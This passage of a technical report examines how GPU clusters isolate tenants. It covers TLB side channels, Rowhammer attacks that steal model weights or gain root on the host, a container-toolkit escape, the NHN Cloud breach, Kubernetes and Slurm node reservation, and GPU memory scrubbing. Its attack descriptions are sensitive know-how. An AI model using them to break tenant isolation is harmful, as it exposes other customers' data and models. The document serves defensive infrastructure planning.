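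When virtual GPUs take turns on a chip, each turn lasts a few milliseconds. Taking turns prevents leaks that depend on two jobs competing at the same instant, but the hardware can still hold traces of one tenant's work when the next tenant's turn begins.

*Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, NDSS security conference, February 2026) describes such a leak through translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), which store recently used translations from a program's virtual addresses to physical ones. Tenants whose virtual GPUs are on one chip share TLBs. An attacker can fill the last-level TLB during its own turn, then see on its next turn which entries the victim replaced.

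The researchers used an NVIDIA A10, which they describe as the standard choice for virtual GPUs in the cloud, and monitored all 256 sets of its last-level TLB. They assumed that the attacker already had a virtual machine on the victim's GPU and controlled nothing outside it. They found that programs on a virtual GPU used the same virtual addresses on every run, even with address randomization on, which made the victim's pattern easier to recognize.

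In one test, the attack identified the web pages a virtual desktop user was visiting, with up to 91% accuracy. In the other, it revealed hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2. Neither test involved an AI job, so the study doesn't establish how much an attacker could learn about training or inference. It does show that tenants can leak information to each other without running at the same instant. Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr rent out virtual GPUs of this general type.

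NVIDIA decided in March 2025 that the leak was not a bug, though it told the researchers that newer GPU designs would isolate TLBs better. Flushing the TLBs at every switch between tenants would probably close this channel, but each tenant would then have to rebuild its address translations every turn.

NVIDIA has declined to treat two of these three leaks as security flaws. An operator who considers them unacceptable can't rely on a patch and will have to change which tenants share a GPU.

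### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer can give an attacker a job's data, rather than just facts about the job as a side channel does. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program activates one row often enough, charge can leak from the cells in the next row until some of their bits flip. Researchers have used this against ordinary server memory for years.

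In 2025, a University of Toronto team extended the technique to GPUs with GPUHammer, which flipped bits in an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The flips damaged the weights of AI models on the card and made the models less accurate, but the attacker couldn't choose what to read or change.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used those bit flips to take over the same card. The attack targeted the page tables, which determine which physical memory each program can reach. A GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory, so they are as vulnerable to bit flips as any other data. By corrupting its own page table, a program that started with only an ordinary user's permissions could read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other tenants' memory.

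The researchers carried out several attacks while the attacker and victim took turns on the card. They extracted secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and weights from a language model. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, which cut the accuracy of AI models from as much as 80% to zero.

GPUBreach then took over the host by using the compromised GPU to corrupt data that the NVIDIA driver treats as valid. This gave the attacker a root shell, meaning full control of the operating system. The IOMMU restricts which parts of host memory a device can access, but it didn't stop the attack because the GPU needs write access to some of the driver's data. GPUBreach therefore threatens even a single-tenant machine if the tenant runs untrusted code.

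GPUBreach assumes that error correction (ECC) is off. That is realistic for some clouds, as the researchers found two unnamed providers that rented out RTX A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Turning ECC on can slow these cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. Until mid-2026, ECC seemed an adequate defence because it had stopped GPUHammer and NVIDIA recommended it.

The Toronto researchers then developed GPUThor, which weakens that defence. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), they flipped bits on all four NVIDIA cards they attacked, the RTX A6000, A5000, A4500 and A4000. With ECC off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer and 758 for GDDRHammer, the strongest attack between the two. Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe GDDRHammer, also from 2026, as an attack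 that starts on the GPU and reaches other parts of the machine.

ECC on these cards can repair one flipped bit in a protected block and detect two. Three flips can cause a wrong "repair" that corrupts the data without warning. On an A6000 with ECC enabled, a day of hammering one section of memory caused 11 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one silent corruption. Each detected error stopped every job on the card until someone reset it.

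ECC still helps a great deal. It corrects most of a very large number of bit flips and turns most of the rest into crashes that an operator can see. But a crash every two hours is a serious problem for the other tenants, and one silent corruption a day shows that ECC no longer gives complete protection. The researchers also obtained a root shell on the host of an A6000 by reusing the exploit from GPUBreach. They advise operators not to share these cards between tenants and to monitor the ECC error counts.

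All these cards use GDDR6 memory. The GPUs in most large AI clusters, such as the H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Lin and colleagues state that nobody had yet demonstrated a GPU Rowhammer attack on it. None of the later attacks that Nazaraliyev and colleagues list in October 2026 targets HBM either. This doesn't prove that HBM is safe, and NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be vulnerable, including Hopper, whose data-centre chips use HBM.

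Like some workstation GPUs, the A10 uses GDDR6 memory. Many clouds divide the A10 into virtual GPUs, but GPUBreach didn't target virtual GPUs or MIG, so it remains unclear how well either would contain an attacker who can flip bits on the underlying card.

### The container escape CVE-2025-23266

An attacker who knows nothing about memory chips can also reach the host through ordinary software errors. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes a server's GPUs available inside containers, and most clusters that run GPU jobs in containers use it. In July 2025, NVIDIA and the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a critical flaw that Wiz had found in the toolkit.

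While a container starts, the toolkit runs helper programs as root on the host. One of these helpers accepted settings from the container image, the package of files that the tenant supplies, so a malicious image could make the helper run the tenant's code as root on the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

The escape works however the operator divides the GPU. A tenant with one small MIG instance could exploit it as easily as a tenant with the whole card, and would gain access to every other container on that host. Running each tenant's containers in a separate virtual machine would limit the damage, since the attacker would control only that tenant's virtual machine and would need a second flaw to escape it.

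### The NHN Cloud breach

In December 2026, the South Korean company NHN Cloud reported a breach that apparently began with a flaw in a GPU driver and reached the hypervisors that separate its customers. NHN Cloud runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. It dates the first intrusion attempt to 29 November. It confirmed the breach on 5 December and notified customers the next day.

KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) summarizes a notice in which NHN Cloud said that an attacker had used a vulnerability in an NVIDIA GPU driver to gain access to a container. The company later found malicious code on some hypervisors, and found that customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with an outside system.

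The first reports said that NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data. Within days, on 8 December, its customer NHN Payco, a payment service, announced the theft of information about some 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants. The Korean reporter 차 (2026) writes in *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’* that NHN Cloud believes the intrusion spread from Gwangju to its data centre in Pangyo, and from there led to the Payco leak.

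The stolen data includes names, phone numbers, account numbers and some national identity numbers. Payco says the important information was encrypted and the attacker didn't obtain the encryption keys (The Korea Times, *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached*, 2026).

As of 9 December, NHN Cloud hadn't identified the flaw or the driver version, or explained what access the attacker needed to exploit it. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) notes that NVIDIA had published five serious driver flaws on 30 September, but it wasn't known whether the attacker used any of them. NHN Cloud hadn't connected the breach to the Container Toolkit, which is separate from the driver. It also hadn't given the total number affected among its more than 7,200 customers.

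The biggest gap is how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisor. A driver flaw could plausibly give an attacker control of the machine that runs the containers. If that machine was a virtual machine, the attacker would still have needed another way to reach the hypervisor. According to ThreatRoundup, the company responded by disabling the programming interface of a compromised management tool and revoking privileges that it believed had leaked. Stolen credentials may therefore have played a part, and could also explain how the intrusion reached a second data centre.

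The breach is good evidence that attackers are exploiting GPU drivers in real clouds, and that the consequences can extend far beyond the GPU. It is weaker evidence about any specific way of sharing a GPU, because NHN Cloud hasn't yet disclosed how it divided the hardware or whether the attacker was a paying customer. Reserving a node for each tenant might not have protected Payco if the attacker moved between data centres through the provider's management system.

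### What each arrangement still shares

The table lists the four main arrangements from most to least exposed. Takeovers count for more than side channels in this ranking because an attacker who controls the host can read everything on it.

| Arrangement | What the tenants still share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time-slicing between containers | The whole GPU in turns, its memory chips, the driver and the host's kernel | GPUBreach took over a GPU and its host under time-slicing |
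| 2. MIG between containers | The driver, the kernel and some GPU hardware, including page counters on the GH200 | Two studies identified language models across instances |
| 3. vGPU between virtual machines | The GPU's TLBs, the vGPU manager and the hypervisor | Up to 91% accuracy in identifying web pages |
| 4. Whole GPU on a shared node | Host processors and memory, connections between chips, and either the driver and kernel or the hypervisor | Earlier studies found leaks through connections between chips |

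Time-slicing comes first because it provides almost no separation at any level. Ranking MIG ahead of vGPU is a closer call. MIG's hardware partitions may leak less through side channels than vGPUs that take turns on the whole chip, but MIG containers share a driver and kernel, and a single flaw in either can expose every tenant on the node.

A vGPU tenant has to attack the vGPU manager or the hypervisor instead, and these have flaws too. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes an error in NVIDIA's vGPU manager that could let a malicious guest run its own code there, although the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw. Running each vGPU on its own MIG partition combines the strengths of both methods and is the better choice on GPUs that support it.

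How well whole-GPU assignment protects a job depends on whether the job runs in a container or a virtual machine. Either way, it removes most of the leaks described here, since no other tenant uses the card's caches, TLBs or memory. But a job in a container still shares the driver and the kernel with its neighbours, and a flaw like the one in the Container Toolkit is just as dangerous as it is under MIG. The risk of takeover is therefore higher for a whole GPU in a container than for a vGPU in a virtual machine. A whole GPU in a virtual machine is the strongest of these arrangements, and an attacker's remaining targets are the hypervisor and the host's own hardware. To keep other tenants away from those too, the operator has to give the job the entire node.

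## Reserving whole nodes for sensitive jobs

Under the placement rule for sensitive work, jobs from different tenants or different sensitivity tiers may not run on the same node at the same time. A job's sensitivity tier, for example "public", "internal" or "restricted", reflects how much harm a leak would do. A tenant's restricted jobs may share a node with each other, but not with the same tenant's internal jobs or another tenant's restricted jobs.

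A suspended job still counts as overlapping, because its data stays in memory while another job runs. "Node" also has to mean the physical server. In Kubernetes, a node is often a virtual machine, and NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* describes a design in which several such machines, each belonging to a different tenant, run on one physical host. The scheduler would then report every tenant on its own node even though they share hardware. An operator who rents out virtual machines therefore also has to apply the rule when placing those machines on servers.

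### Taints, tolerations and labels in Kubernetes

A taint is a mark on a Kubernetes node that keeps pods off it. A toleration is an entry in a pod's specification that exempts the pod from a matching taint. Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* defines three taint effects. NoSchedule keeps new pods off the node but lets running pods stay, while NoExecute also evicts running pods. PreferNoSchedule is unsuitable for a security rule because the scheduler may still put a pod without a matching toleration on the node.

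A toleration only removes an obstacle. A pod that has one may use the reserved nodes, but it may also use every untainted node in the cluster. To confine the pod, the operator has to label the reserved nodes and make the pod require that label:

```yaml
spec:
  tolerations:
  - key: tier
    operator: Equal
    value: restricted
    effect: NoSchedule
  nodeSelector:
    node-restriction.kubernetes.io/tier: restricted
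```

The last two lines are a node selector, the simplest way to require a label. Node affinity allows more complicated conditions, but only its "required" form enforces the rule. With the "preferred" form, the pod runs elsewhere if no matching node is free.

Suppose a cluster has 20 reserved nodes, with both the taint and the label, and 80 ordinary nodes with neither.

| What the pod's specification contains | Nodes it can use |
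|---|---|
| Neither | The 80 ordinary nodes |
| Toleration only | All 100 |
| Node selector only | None, so the pod waits |
| Both | The 20 reserved nodes |

Setting the toleration but forgetting the selector is the dangerous mistake, because the sensitive job still starts normally, possibly on a server full of other tenants' jobs. If someone forgets the toleration instead, the job never starts and its owner reports the problem.

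This configuration reserves nodes for a tier, but two tenants in that tier can still run on the same node. The operator can prevent that with a separate taint and label for each tenant. Kubernetes also offers inter-pod anti-affinity, which uses pod labels instead of node labels. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, the scheduler won't place a pod in a pool where another tenant's pod is running.

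If each tenant has its own namespace, as is usual in Kubernetes, the rule in that example won't detect other tenants' pods, because it checks only the pod's own namespace unless the operator specifies otherwise. It also misses pods that have no tenant label. The Kubernetes project advises against this method in clusters of more than several hundred nodes because it slows scheduling, so per-tenant taints are the better choice for a large GPU cluster.

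An operator may already taint GPU nodes to keep out pods that don't need a GPU. That taint can't also reserve nodes for one tenant, because Kubernetes has an optional component that adds the matching toleration to any pod requesting a GPU, whoever submitted it.

### Exclusive nodes in Slurm

Slurm groups nodes into partitions, which are queues with their own limits and access rules. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, documents several settings that control who can share a node.

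| Setting | Jobs that can share a node | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OverSubscribe=NO (the default) | Any, on separate processor cores | Doesn't reserve the node |
| OverSubscribe=EXCLUSIVE | None | Small jobs leave most of a node idle |
| ExclusiveUser=YES | Jobs of one user | That user's sensitive and ordinary jobs can mix |
| Security label taken from the account | Jobs charged to one account | Needs a separate account for each tenant and tier |
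| Free-text security label | Jobs with the same label | Users can pick any label unless the operator adds a check |

Users can also request exclusive use for a single job. According to SchedMD, the partition's setting takes precedence over the job's, so an operator should set exclusivity on the partition rather than rely on users to remember to request it.

An exclusive job receives all the node's processors and GPUs, but only the memory it requested, because Slurm can suspend a job and run another in its place while the suspended job stays in memory. A partition for sensitive jobs should therefore not use suspension. Slurm can instead cancel or requeue a job to make way for another.

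With Slurm's normal method of allocating resources, the default setting, OverSubscribe=NO, stops two jobs from sharing a core but not a node. SchedMD's *Sharing Consumable Resources* describes two partitions that both use this setting and contain the same nodes. A node can then run a job from each partition at the same time. A reserved partition that relies on its access rules to keep other jobs off its nodes therefore needs nodes that belong to no other partition.

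Even the right setting can fail without warning. Yeager (2020), in *Multiple jobs on a node despite Oversubscribe=EXCLUSIVE*, reported that one user's job on an NVIDIA cluster was running on two nodes, each of which also had a job from a different user. SchedMD's support engineer found that the cluster used an older method of allocating nodes, for which EXCLUSIVE isn't a valid value. Slurm had evidently accepted the setting without enforcing it. Yeager discovered the problem in a list of running jobs, and had not seen it on another cluster with nearly the same configuration.

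The security labels in the table come from a Slurm feature that restricts which jobs share nodes. According to SchedMD's *Multi-Category Security (MCS) Guide*, a node takes on the label of the job it is running, and the scheduler can limit the node to jobs with the same label. Free-text labels fit the placement rule best because one label can combine a tenant and a tier.

By default, however, the feature applies only to jobs that ask for it. To apply it to every job, the operator has to choose both "enforced", which gives every job a label, and "select", which makes the scheduler always compare labels. With "enforced" and "noselect", jobs with different labels can still share a node. With "enforced" and "select", jobs with different labels also can't preempt each other, so one tenant's job can't suspend another's and take over its node.

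Slurm operators can control entry to a reserved partition in several ways. They can, for example, list the accounts or user groups that may use it, require each job to name a reservation (a block of resources set aside in advance), or let only the root user allocate its nodes, so that all jobs must go through a separate job manager. These controls don't separate the permitted jobs from each other, so the partition still needs an exclusive setting or labels.

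### How a reservation fails

In many Kubernetes clusters, tenants write their own pod specifications, including the tolerations. A tenant who knows the name of a taint can add a matching toleration and run pods on nodes reserved for someone else. Salesforce's *Looking at the Kubernetes Control Plane for Multi-Tenancy* points out that Kubernetes' ordinary permission system can't prevent this. It can control whether a user creates pods, but not which tolerations those pods contain.

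Preventing it requires admission control, which inspects each request before Kubernetes saves it. Kubernetes has two built-in controllers for this. PodNodeSelector ties a namespace to nodes with a given label, and PodTolerationRestriction checks a pod's tolerations against a list of permitted ones. Both are still in alpha and are off by default in version 1.36.

The documentation's example for the second controller sets a list for the sensitive namespace. That list is useful, but the tenants to keep out are in the other namespaces, so those namespaces also need lists, or the cluster needs a default list that covers them.

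Operators can also write their own rules with an external policy tool such as Gatekeeper or Kyverno. AWS recommends using one policy to add the correct toleration and affinity to every pod in a tenant's namespace, and another to check the result before Kubernetes accepts it. The tool usually has three seconds or less to respond. If it doesn't, Kubernetes either rejects the request or lets it through unchecked, depending on the configuration. For a security rule, Kubernetes must be set to reject the request, even though an outage of the policy tool will then stop new jobs. Kubernetes' own ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which is on by default, avoids the outside call, but the operator still has to write the rule.

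If a pod's specification names a particular node, the pod also bypasses the scheduler, and a NoSchedule taint won't keep it off that node. If the node has a NoExecute taint, the kubelet (the Kubernetes agent on each node) ejects the pod unless it has a matching toleration. Reserved nodes should therefore have both kinds of taint, and an admission rule should reject tenants' pods that name a node.

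Some software, such as networking components, has to run on every node, so no cluster can follow the placement rule strictly. These components have very broad tolerations, and AWS warns that changing those tolerations can break the cluster. The operator needs a short list of permitted services and has to treat each one as part of the trusted system. Google Cloud's *Isolate your workloads in dedicated node pools* adds that a background service with elevated permissions can help an attacker on a compromised node gain further privileges. The operator should also stop tenants from copying these broad tolerations into their own pods.

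If a kubelet could change its node's labels freely, an attacker who had taken over an ordinary node could use the kubelet's credentials to label the node "restricted" and wait for the scheduler to send it sensitive jobs. The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-279* reserved the prefix node-restriction.kubernetes.io for labels that only administrators may set. A component called NodeRestriction enforces this and stops a kubelet from changing its node's taints. Kubernetes 1.36 doesn't enable NodeRestriction by default, but Amazon's managed Kubernetes service does.

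Operators can easily lose this protection by copying AWS's sample policies. AWS explains the protected prefix and uses it in its first configuration, but the sample policies use a plain "tenant" label, which NodeRestriction doesn't protect. Operators who copy them should change the label. The prefix also doesn't help if the compromised node is already in the reserved pool, because the scheduler will still send it sensitive jobs.

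A node should be empty before it joins or leaves the reserved pool. Kubernetes checks labels only when it places a pod, so a sensitive job keeps running after an administrator removes the node's label. If the administrator also removes the taint, ordinary jobs can start beside it. When a node joins the pool with only a NoSchedule taint, the ordinary jobs already on it keep running, and a sensitive job can start beside them.

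Finally, tenants with separate nodes may still share a control plane. According to the Kubernetes documentation, an attacker who escapes from a container can use the permissions of the kubelet or of another pod on the node to reach tenants on other nodes. Google Cloud says a compromised node can read many of the cluster's resources, including the list of all pods and namespaces.

Salesforce hired the security company Atredis Partners to examine this route, assuming an attacker who had already escaped from a container. The review found no severe vulnerability in the Kubernetes control plane, which suggests that node separation gives real protection. Salesforce still recommends node separation only as a second layer behind hardened containers, and advises against giving tenants direct access to the Kubernetes interface. The review didn't cover vulnerabilities in the network software, which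 can be another route between nodes.

### What each kind of reservation still shares

An operator can reserve a node for the length of one job, keep a permanent pool of nodes for a tenant or tier, or build the tenant a separate cluster.

| | Exclusive node for one job | Permanent pool for one tenant | Separate cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tenants on the node during the job | None | None | None, if the cluster has its own servers |
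| Other tenants on the node before and after | Any, potentially after every job | Only when the pool changes | Only when servers change hands |
| Scheduler and control plane | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Cluster-wide background services | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Provider's management systems, network and storage | Shared | Shared | Often shared |

Per-job exclusivity gives as much protection from neighbours as a permanent single-tenant pool, but it depends much more on clearing nodes between tenants. If 20 tenants take turns on a node in a day, the operator has to clear it correctly 20 times, while a single-tenant pool may go months without changing tenants. A pool for a whole tier falls in between, since tenants still follow one another onto its nodes. It also needs an exclusive setting to stop them from sharing a node at the same time.

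A separate cluster also removes the shared control plane. AWS calls the cluster the only Kubernetes construct that provides a strong security boundary. The disadvantages are that each cluster has its own control plane to pay for, managing them all takes special tools, and tenants in one cluster can't use spare capacity in another. Separate clusters may also still share the provider's own management systems, which were a possible route in the NHN Cloud breach.

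### What published guidance requires

NIST's container security guide recommends that containers share a host's operating-system kernel only if they have the same purpose, sensitivity and exposure to threats. Even a company with no outside customers would therefore have to separate its most sensitive models from routine work to follow this recommendation.

Guidance for GPU clouds focuses on tenants. NVIDIA says that tenants must not share a Kubernetes cluster if they can access its API, and that each worker virtual machine should belong to one tenant only. The company allows tenants to share the underlying physical servers, but advises operators to be able to dedicate servers to a tenant as well.

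The research firm SemiAnalysis rates GPU clouds under a scheme called ClusterMAX, whose security criteria call for strong isolation between tenants and don't accept namespaces or containers alone. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) quotes the criterion, which lists vCluster's own "Private Nodes" product as an acceptable method. The company has an obvious interest in that advice, but it usefully points out that a separate control plane for each tenant doesn't stop an attacker who escapes from a container on a shared node. Each tenant also needs separate nodes and a separate network.

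Private Nodes can be bare-metal servers or virtual machines, so meeting the ClusterMAX criterion doesn't guarantee that a tenant has a server to itself. A customer who wants that has to ask for it.

Google Cloud recommends a sandbox, which gives each pod its own kernel, and suggests a dedicated node pool only for customers who can't use a sandbox. This advice is meant to contain a job that an attacker may have compromised, mainly by keeping it away from the privileged services that run the cluster. A sensitive job instead needs protection from other people's code, and putting it in a sandbox does little to stop another job from measuring delays in a GPU they share.

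These documents all treat containers as insufficient isolation between tenants who don't trust each other, but they differ on whether those tenants need separate servers. The Kubernetes documentation comes closest to giving a test for this, suggesting dedicated hardware in extreme cases where virtual machines aren't an adequate security boundary.

### The cost of idle GPUs

The main drawback of reserving a node is that nobody else can use its hardware. The following figures are examples, not measurements, and assume servers with eight GPUs.

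| Example | GPUs reserved | GPUs in use | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 3-GPU job alone on a node | 8 | 3 | 62.5% |
| Jobs of 3, 3 and 2 GPUs, each alone on a node | 24 | 8 | 66.7% |
| The same three jobs together on one node | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| One 64-GPU training job | 64 | 64 | 0% |
| A 20-node pool used at 60% | 160 | 96 | 40%, or 8 nodes |

The 3-GPU job costs about 2.7 times (8/3) as much per working GPU as it would on a fully used server. If all three jobs belong to the same tenant and tier, the placement rule allows them to share a node, so a scheduler that gives each job its own node wastes 16 GPUs with no benefit under the rule. Slurm's labels or a per-tenant pool in Kubernetes would avoid that waste.

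The two kinds of waste can multiply. Suppose "60% used" means that 12 of the pool's 20 nodes have a job, and that each job uses three GPUs but has exclusive use of its node. Then only 36 of the 160 GPUs, or 22.5%, are working. Slurm's records of allocated GPUs would still show 60%, because Slurm allocates all eight of a node's GPUs to an exclusive job. The operator has to measure GPU activity to see the difference.

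Reserving a whole node is most wasteful for small inference jobs. Zambianco, Fasol and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025), in *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds*, estimate that a chatbot based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model needs 14 to 16 GB of GPU memory and fits in a 20 GB partition of an A100. On a server with eight 80 GB cards, that partition is about 3% of the GPU memory. Reserving the server for one such chatbot would be hard to justify unless its prompts were extremely sensitive.

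The right baseline for a reservation is the use the nodes would get in a shared cluster, which also has idle capacity. If the 20 nodes would be 80% busy there, four would be idle anyway and the reservation wastes only four more. Zambianco and colleagues show that sharing can also leave capacity unusable. MIG partitions can begin only at certain positions on a GPU, so a single 10 GB partition in the wrong place on an otherwise empty A100 blocks any 40 GB partition that uses four of the GPU's seven compute slices.

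An operator can recover some of the cost by lending idle reserved nodes to other tenants. Each node needs clearing before the loan to remove the sensitive tenant's data, and again afterwards to remove anything the borrower may have planted. Lending gives the pool much the same exposure as per-job exclusivity, so it makes sense only if the operator has good evidence that clearing works.

### Virtual machines or no shared hardware

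Virtual machines let an operator avoid much of this waste. On an eight-GPU server, one tenant's virtual machine can have three GPUs and another's the remaining five, with a hypervisor between them. The tenants don't share GPUs or a kernel, so a container escape alone doesn't give one tenant access to the other. NVIDIA describes sharing hosts as a trade-off between utilization and isolation, and leaves the choice to the operator.

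The argument depends on the hypervisor, which NVIDIA states should protect tenants against contention for resources, memory leaks and leaks through the processor's caches. These are requirements, not evidence that any particular hypervisor meets them. NHN Cloud found malicious code on some of its hypervisors, but hasn't explained how it got there. vCluster, which sells software for both approaches, concedes that every isolation layer has a history of vulnerabilities.

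A tenant that shares no hardware doesn't need to trust the hypervisor to keep other tenants out. This also protects against undiscovered leaks between jobs, which matters because researchers have found many in 2026 alone. But bare metal exposes the server's firmware to each tenant in turn.

An operator can give the tenant a single virtual machine that takes up the whole server. The tenant then shares the server with no other tenant, and the hypervisor prevents it from accessing the firmware. For the most sensitive tier, this is better than either bare metal or a shared host if the operator is willing to maintain the hypervisor.

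For lower tiers, the decision to reserve whole nodes should depend mostly on job size. A large training run fills its servers anyway, so banning shared hardware adds almost no cost, and such runs often hold a company's most valuable weights. The same ban can more than double the cost of small inference jobs. For these, a whole GPU in a virtual machine on a shared server is a reasonable compromise, unless a leak from a single job would do serious harm.

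## How GPU memory is cleared

Reserving a node protects a tenant's data only until the node passes to someone else, so the operator then has to erase what the tenant left. For GPU memory, this normally means overwriting it with zeros. The driver or the GPU's firmware can do this when a job frees the memory, when the next job allocates it, or when the GPU resets or its driver starts. If everything works, the next tenant gets zeroed memory in all three cases, but the timing determines how long the old data stays on the GPU and what survives a crash.

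### Clearing on free, on allocation and at start-up

If the driver clears memory when it is freed, the old data disappears soon after the job ends. Linux offers the same option for host memory. Its main advantage, according to LKDDB's *CONFIG_INIT_ON_FREE_DEFAULT_ON*, is that data spends less time in memory, so an attacker who later examines the machine's memory directly can't recover it.

The disadvantage is that the driver has to keep track of which memory it still needs to erase. If only the job crashes, the driver keeps running, takes back the job's memory and clears it as usual. Most GPU faults seem to crash only the job. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours in which memory-access errors made up 94% of reported faults. But if the driver or the whole machine crashes, memory that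 was in use or waiting to be erased can keep its contents, and the restarted driver may have no record of which pages those were.

Clearing on allocation avoids this problem. The driver wipes each page just before the next job receives it, so it doesn't matter whether an earlier erasure finished. Until then, however, the old data can stay in free memory for hours or days. An ordinary program can't read free memory, but an attacker who corrupts the GPU's page tables, as GPUBreach did, can read all of it.

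A full wipe at every reset or driver start would remove whatever a crash left behind, but it isn't enough on its own for a shared GPU, because many jobs can run between restarts. Operators also have a reason to keep the driver running. NVIDIA acknowledges that GPUs start more slowly with its open driver and suggests a background service that initializes them in advance. A reset doesn't necessarily erase anything. On the Quadro card that Maurice and colleagues tested, data survived a reset and disappeared only when they cut the power.

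| When the driver clears memory | After a job crashes | After the driver or machine crashes | How long old data normally stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| On free | Driver clears the job's memory as usual | Memory in use or awaiting erasure can keep its data | Until the erasure finishes |
| On allocation | Next allocation clears it | Next allocation clears it | Until another job needs the memory |
| At reset or driver start | Data stays until the next restart | Restart clears it, if the wipe covers all memory | Possibly weeks |

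Clearing on free combined with a full wipe at every start would cover both kinds of crash without leaving old data in free memory.

### The scrubber in NVIDIA's open driver

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux kernel driver. New servers built on Grace Hopper or Blackwell need this open version because the older closed one doesn't work with them, according to *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024). But the published code covers only part of what the driver does, since much of its logic runs in closed firmware on the GPU.

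A comment in NVIDIA's memory-management code, dated 2023, states that "Scrub on Free is enabled by default for GK110+". GK110 is the chip in the Tesla K20, the card on which Maurice and colleagues recovered another user's data in 2014. NVIDIA probably made scrubbing the default after releasing the driver they tested.

The driver erases memory using a component called the scrubber. In NVIDIA's 2022 code, the driver creates one scrubber for the GPU's memory, or one for each instance if MIG is on. The scrubber opens a channel to a copy engine, a unit that moves data without using the GPU's multiprocessors. When a job frees memory, the driver passes the pages' physical addresses to the scrubber. The scrubber numbers each page, uses the copy engine to overwrite it, and adds it to a list that holds about 4,000 entries.

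The copy engine updates a counter as it finishes erasing each page. The scrubber reads the counter to see which pages are done and returns those to the driver's page allocator, which can then give them to another job. If a new job needs pages that haven't been erased yet, the driver can delay the job until the counter reaches those pages' numbers. Most of the erasing can therefore happen in the background while the multiprocessors do other work.

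The scrubber treats a page as clean once the counter has passed that page's number. It doesn't read the page back to confirm that it contains zeros, so the driver wouldn't detect a false report of success from the copy engine.

The list of pending erasures exists only in the driver's memory, so a driver crash destroys it. An orderly shutdown can also leave data behind, because the driver waits for the remaining erasures only until a timeout, then logs an error and discards the list. An operator who finds that error should assume that clearing failed.

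It isn't clear that the next start makes up for a lost list. According to another comment in the 2023 code, the start-up scrubs cover the region that the driver reserves for itself. Jobs keep their data elsewhere. Firmware might wipe the rest during a reset, but the open code doesn't establish that. The driver therefore protects well against a crashed job, but after a node crash, the operator should deliberately wipe the GPU memory before giving it to another tenant.

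In one case, the GPU's firmware clears memory at start-up. Wang (2026), in *gpu*, proposes adding this step to Nova, a new Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs. The step runs only if the firmware's reserved memory exceeds 256 MB, which happens when virtual GPUs are enabled. Its purpose is to stop the firmware from hanging during start-up. The proposal adds the step to only one of Nova's two start-up sequences and doesn't specify how much memory the firmware clears. The proposal is therefore weak evidence that restarting a GPU removes a tenant's data.

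An administrator can use one driver setting to turn off the clearing of memory when it is freed. A separate setting disables the page allocator that the scrubber works with, so an operator should check both settings on every node.

The code quoted here is also several years old. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a later study that used driver versions 550 and 570, still describes a copy engine as the normal way to clear memory. NVIDIA has since released version 615.71.09 (*615 release feedback & discussion*, NVIDIA developer forum). Clearing on free is probably still the default, but an operator should confirm this in the source code of the version it runs.

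### Who controls the driver

With containers, the operator controls the driver's settings, and the driver keeps running when a container dies.

When a hypervisor passes a whole GPU to a virtual machine, the operator can't rely on the driver to clear GPU memory, because the virtual machine loads its own driver. If the hypervisor destroys the virtual machine abruptly, the driver's list of pending erasures is lost. The next tenant also runs its own driver and can change its settings, so that driver may not clear the memory before the tenant reads it. Operators have the same problem on bare metal.

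Assigning a whole GPU to a virtual machine is among the best ways to isolate tenants from each other, but it depends more than containers do on the operator controlling a memory wipe between tenants. For example, after each tenancy the operator could attach the GPU to a trusted system, overwrite its memory and check the result. A reset might be enough if NVIDIA committed to having resets wipe all memory.

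### AMD's optional clearing mode

The scrubber only clears off-chip memory. AMD responded to LeftoverLocals by creating a separate operating mode to deal with data left on the chip. This mode stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between processes.

Clearing memory wouldn't be enough if processes could still overlap, because another process might read the data before the GPU erased it. The Mesa driver's attempted fix had this problem.

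The mode is off until an administrator turns it on. AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that would otherwise run several processes at once, and the slowdown grows with the number of processes. Clearing the registers adds a smaller delay. An operator who already gives each job a whole GPU should therefore see little slowdown, unless the job itself consists of several processes. The slowdown could be large on a GPU that many small jobs share, but those jobs also need the mode most.

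AMD provides separate software for isolating virtual machines and for isolating processes within one system. Its July 2025 list includes these data-centre accelerators:

| Accelerator | Between virtual machines | Between processes on one system |
|---|---|---|
| MI210 | Host driver 7.0.5 and a firmware update | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| MI250 | Not applicable | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| MI300A | Not applicable | ROCm 6.2.4 |
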